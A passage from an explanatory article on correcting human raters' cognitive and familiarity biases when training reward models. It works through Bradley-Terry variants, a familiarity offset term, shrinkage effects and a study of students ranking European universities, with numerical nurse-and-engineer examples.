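The method depends on how well the judge recognizes the bias. For the 21 biases that the judge recognized more than 85 percent of the time, training with the adjusted β raised the share of correct answers by over 80 percentage points compared with a fixed β. For the four that it recognized less than 55 percent of the time, the gain was at most one point.

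BRU covers eight biases, including anchoring, the gambler's fallacy and the sunk cost fallacy, but not familiarity. CogBias focuses on biases that matter in management. The examples in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) include confirmation bias, loss aversion and in-group favoritism. Neither BRU nor CogBias could test the effect of unequal knowledge, because no people labeled the pairs and so no rater could know one answer's subject better than the other's.

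This bias would also be hard for the judge to recognize, because it receives the question, the two answers and the choice, but nothing about the person who chose. It assigns the same β to a nurse who picks a dose calculation because she knows the method as to a nurse who knows both methods and picks that calculation because it is better.

### What a lower β can't do

Suppose 65 percent of raters choose a wound-care text over an equally good bridge text. The formula predicts an even split for texts with equal scores, whatever the β, so the reward model can fit the labels only by scoring the wound-care text higher. With a β of 1, this false gap is 0.62 points. If the developer lowers β to 0.5 for this pair, the gap doubles to 1.24 points, because a less reliable rater would need a larger difference in quality to show the same preference.

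Giving the labels less weight in the training loss, without changing β in the formula, avoids the doubling but leaves the gap at 0.62. But a real reward model scores many texts with one network, so a pair with a low weight affects the network less than other pairs do. This reduces the bias if the other pairs contain better information about the same texts, or about texts with the same features.

In one experiment, Horter and colleagues set β by how likely a question was to trigger a bias, regardless of which answer the rater had chosen. All labels on a pair then had the same β, and the model gave the correct BRU answer 9.4 percent of the time, compared with 9.9 percent for a fixed β of 1. Their main method can reverse the majority because it treats the two possible choices differently.

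To remove the bias, a method that weights or adjusts labels needs to know which choice is the mistake. In one experiment, each CogBias question had one biased and one correct label, so the labels alone didn't show which answer was right. Training with a fixed β led to 47.9 percent correct answers, and training with the judge's β led to 82.7 percent. The improvement must have come from the judge, which identified the more biased answer 82.2 percent of the time on separate questions, after a correction based on 20 checked examples per bias. For the nurse's labels, the developer would need a judge that can tell a good bridge text from a bad one, and such a judge could label the pair itself.

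Down-weighting the labels of less informed people helps only if somebody better informed has labeled the same items. In the earlier example of 100 nurses and two equally good dose calculations, A got 62 percent of the votes because 80 of the nurses knew only A's method. If each of those 80 counts for a tenth of a vote, A's share falls to 54 percent. Without the 20 informed nurses, A's share would be 65 percent no matter how much weight the 80 were given.

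### Adding familiarity to the formula

To represent a preference between equally good items, a model needs a term that doesn't depend on their quality. Bugakova and colleagues built such a model, FactorBT, in which a rater sometimes judges by quality and sometimes reacts to an irrelevant feature that the developer has recorded, such as which item was on the left. If a rater reacts to the feature half the time and picks the favored item in 80 percent of those cases, the model predicts a 65 to 35 split between two items with equal quality scores.

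FactorBT was tested on comparisons affected by something close to a familiarity bias. Workers on Toloka, a labeling platform run by the search company Yandex, compared pages of search results from Yandex and Google. The pages didn't name the search engine, but some workers could recognize the design, and they tended to favor Yandex. In one dataset, the workers compared Google's first page of results with Yandex's fifth, so Google should have won.

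Both FactorBT and the ordinary Bradley-Terry model ranked Google higher. When the researchers added simulated workers who always chose the left page, FactorBT's estimate changed less than the Bradley-Terry model's. On a second dataset, they added some workers who always chose the left page and some who always chose Yandex, and Crowd-BT was more stable than FactorBT. The results support recording possible sources of bias, but don't show that FactorBT is the best way to use the records.

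A simpler approach adds the bias directly to the score. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026) describes BARP, a model by Ferrara and colleagues in which each rater has a bias that changes the perceived quality of items from a particular group. For knowledge asymmetry, the corresponding term is δ, the familiarity offset, multiplied by the difference in familiarity:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B + δ(f_A − f_B)))

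f_A is 1 if the rater knows the method or subject of A and 0 if not, and f_B is the same for B. A rater who knows only A adds δ to A's lead, and a rater who knows only B subtracts it. If a rater knows both or neither, the term disappears. When training is finished, the developer drops the δ term and scores texts with r alone.

Suppose that nurses who know the method in answer A choose it 70 percent of the time, and that nurses who know the method in B choose A 40 percent of the time. The log-odds, ln(P / (1 − P)), convert these percentages into score differences of 0.85 and −0.41. The first is the true gap plus δ, and the second is the true gap minus δ. Their average, 0.22, is the true gap, and half the distance between them, 0.63, is δ. With a gap of 0.22, a nurse equally familiar with both methods would choose A 55.5 percent of the time.

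| Labels used | A's share | Score difference |
|---|---|---|
| Nurses who know A's method | 70% | 0.85 |
| Nurses who know B's method | 40% | −0.41 |
| Average of the two log-odds | 55.5% | 0.22 |
| Pool in which 80% know A's method | 64% | 0.58 |
| Pool in which 80% know B's method | 46% | −0.16 |

Without the adjustment, the winner depends on whom the developer happened to hire. The groups don't have to be the same size, though a small one makes the estimate less precise. With 100 nurses in each group, the gap of 0.22 has a standard error of 0.15, so it could still be zero. The developer would need about 175 nurses in each group to rule out zero at the 95 percent level. If δ is the same for many pairs, the developer can estimate it from all of them together and needs fewer labels for each pair.

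Weighting can give almost the same result as the formula if the weights balance the two groups instead of reflecting how reliable each rater seems. In a pool where 80 percent of the nurses know A's method, each label from the smaller group counts four times. A's share is then 55 percent, close to the formula's 55.5 percent.

If the formula is right, nurses who know both methods should choose A about 55.5 percent of the time. If they choose it 70 percent of the time instead, the groups differ by something other than a fixed offset.

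### If the raters shrink their estimates

The formula assumes a fixed advantage for the familiar item, but the quiz experiments fit shrinkage better. Take the earlier nurses, with a ρ of 0.9 for wound care and 0.3 for bridges, and engineers with the reverse, and suppose both groups expect an average quality of 0. If v_W and v_B are the true qualities, the nurses' score difference is 0.9v_W − 0.3v_B and the engineers' is 0.3v_W − 0.9v_B. The average is

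0.6 × (v_W − v_B)

Averaging the nurses' and engineers' judgments puts the two texts in the right order but understates the gap between them by 40 percent. If the wound-care text has a quality of 1 and the other text a quality of 2, nurses put the wound-care text 0.3 points ahead and engineers put it 1.5 points behind. On average it is 0.6 points behind, but the true gap is 1 point. If averaging understates every gap by the same factor, the ranking of the texts stays correct, and the smaller rewards have the same effect as a stronger penalty for moving away from the original model.

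But a single δ for all pairs can fail. When both texts have a quality of 1, the nurses and engineers are at 0.6 and −0.6, so δ is 0.6. When both have a quality of −1, δ is −0.6. If good and bad pairs are equally common, the fitted δ is close to zero and the adjustment does almost nothing. With 80 percent nurses, the wound-care text still gets about 59 percent of the labels in the good pair and 41 percent in the bad one. Averaging the two groups' rates within each pair gives 50 percent for both pairs.

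The earlier test with planted mistakes would show which kind of bias is present. With an offset, δ is about the same for pairs of sound texts and pairs of flawed ones, while with shrinkage it has opposite signs for the two kinds of pair. If the labels show shrinkage, the developer should balance the groups pair by pair, or let δ depend on the average quality of the pair.

The average reliably favors the better text only when the two groups' gaps in knowledge mirror each other. If the engineers know a fair amount about wounds, with a ρ of 0.6 instead of 0.3, the average becomes 0.75v_W − 0.6v_B, which favors the wound-care text when both are good. With a quality of 1 for the wound-care text and 1.2 for the bridge text, the average slightly favors the wound-care text even though it is worse.

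### What the raters have to be like

All of these corrections require a record of which items each rater knows. Asking raters may not be enough, because some claim knowledge they don't have. If a fifth of the nurses in each group belong in the other, the estimate of δ falls from 0.63 to 0.37, but A's balanced share barely changes, from 55.5 to 55.2 percent. One-sided errors change the share more. If a fifth of the nurses who say they know B's method know only A's, and the other group is accurate, A's share rises to 58.5 percent. A short test on each method would be safer than asking raters whether they know it.

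There also have to be raters of both kinds. If every nurse knows A's method and none knows B's, and 70 percent of them prefer A, then A could be better by 0.85 points, or the answers could be equally good and δ could be 0.85. More labels from the same nurses can't show which is true. For subjects that almost everyone knows, such as cooking, it may be impossible to find a group with the opposite gap.

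The hardest condition is that the two groups want the same things from a text. *Accounting for Individual Differences in Bradley-Terry Models by Means of Recursive Partitioning* (Strobl, Wickelmaier and Zeileis, 2009) analyzes real comparisons in which knowledge and preference were mixed. In the study, 303 first-year students in Vienna compared six European universities, two at a time, as places to study abroad. The method fits the Bradley-Terry formula to everyone, checks whether the scores vary with any recorded characteristic, splits the students by the one that matters most, and repeats this within each group.

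The first split was between students with good and poor Italian. Leaving ties aside, the fitted scores imply that students with good Italian but poor Spanish would choose Milan over London 44 percent of the time, compared with 16 percent for students with poor Italian and poor French. A developer could run the same analysis, splitting labelers by their knowledge of each method, to see whether that knowledge changes the labels.

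But the difference between these students is not an error, because a student who speaks Italian will get more out of a year in Milan. Averaging the two groups' log-odds gives 28 percent, which describes neither group. Nurses who know the chain-of-units method may likewise prefer it because it suits their work, and a developer who wants to know what users find useful should keep that preference.

Balancing also does not correct mistakes that both groups make. Stockholm scored low in every group, likely because most students thought the lectures were in Swedish, when they were actually in English, according to Strobl and colleagues. Similarly, if nurses and engineers both expect bridge texts to be half a point worse than they are, the balanced average is still 0.2 points too low.

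Random assignment would deal with the difference in values. Researchers could recruit nurses who know neither method, teach half of them one method and half the other, and then have everyone compare the same pairs of calculations. The two groups would start with similar preferences, so any difference in their labels would come from what they had learned. A method that a nurse learned last week may affect her less than one she has used for ten years, so the experiment could underestimate δ. But the size of δ would not affect the experiment's estimate of the gap between the two answers, as long as the two lessons work equally well.
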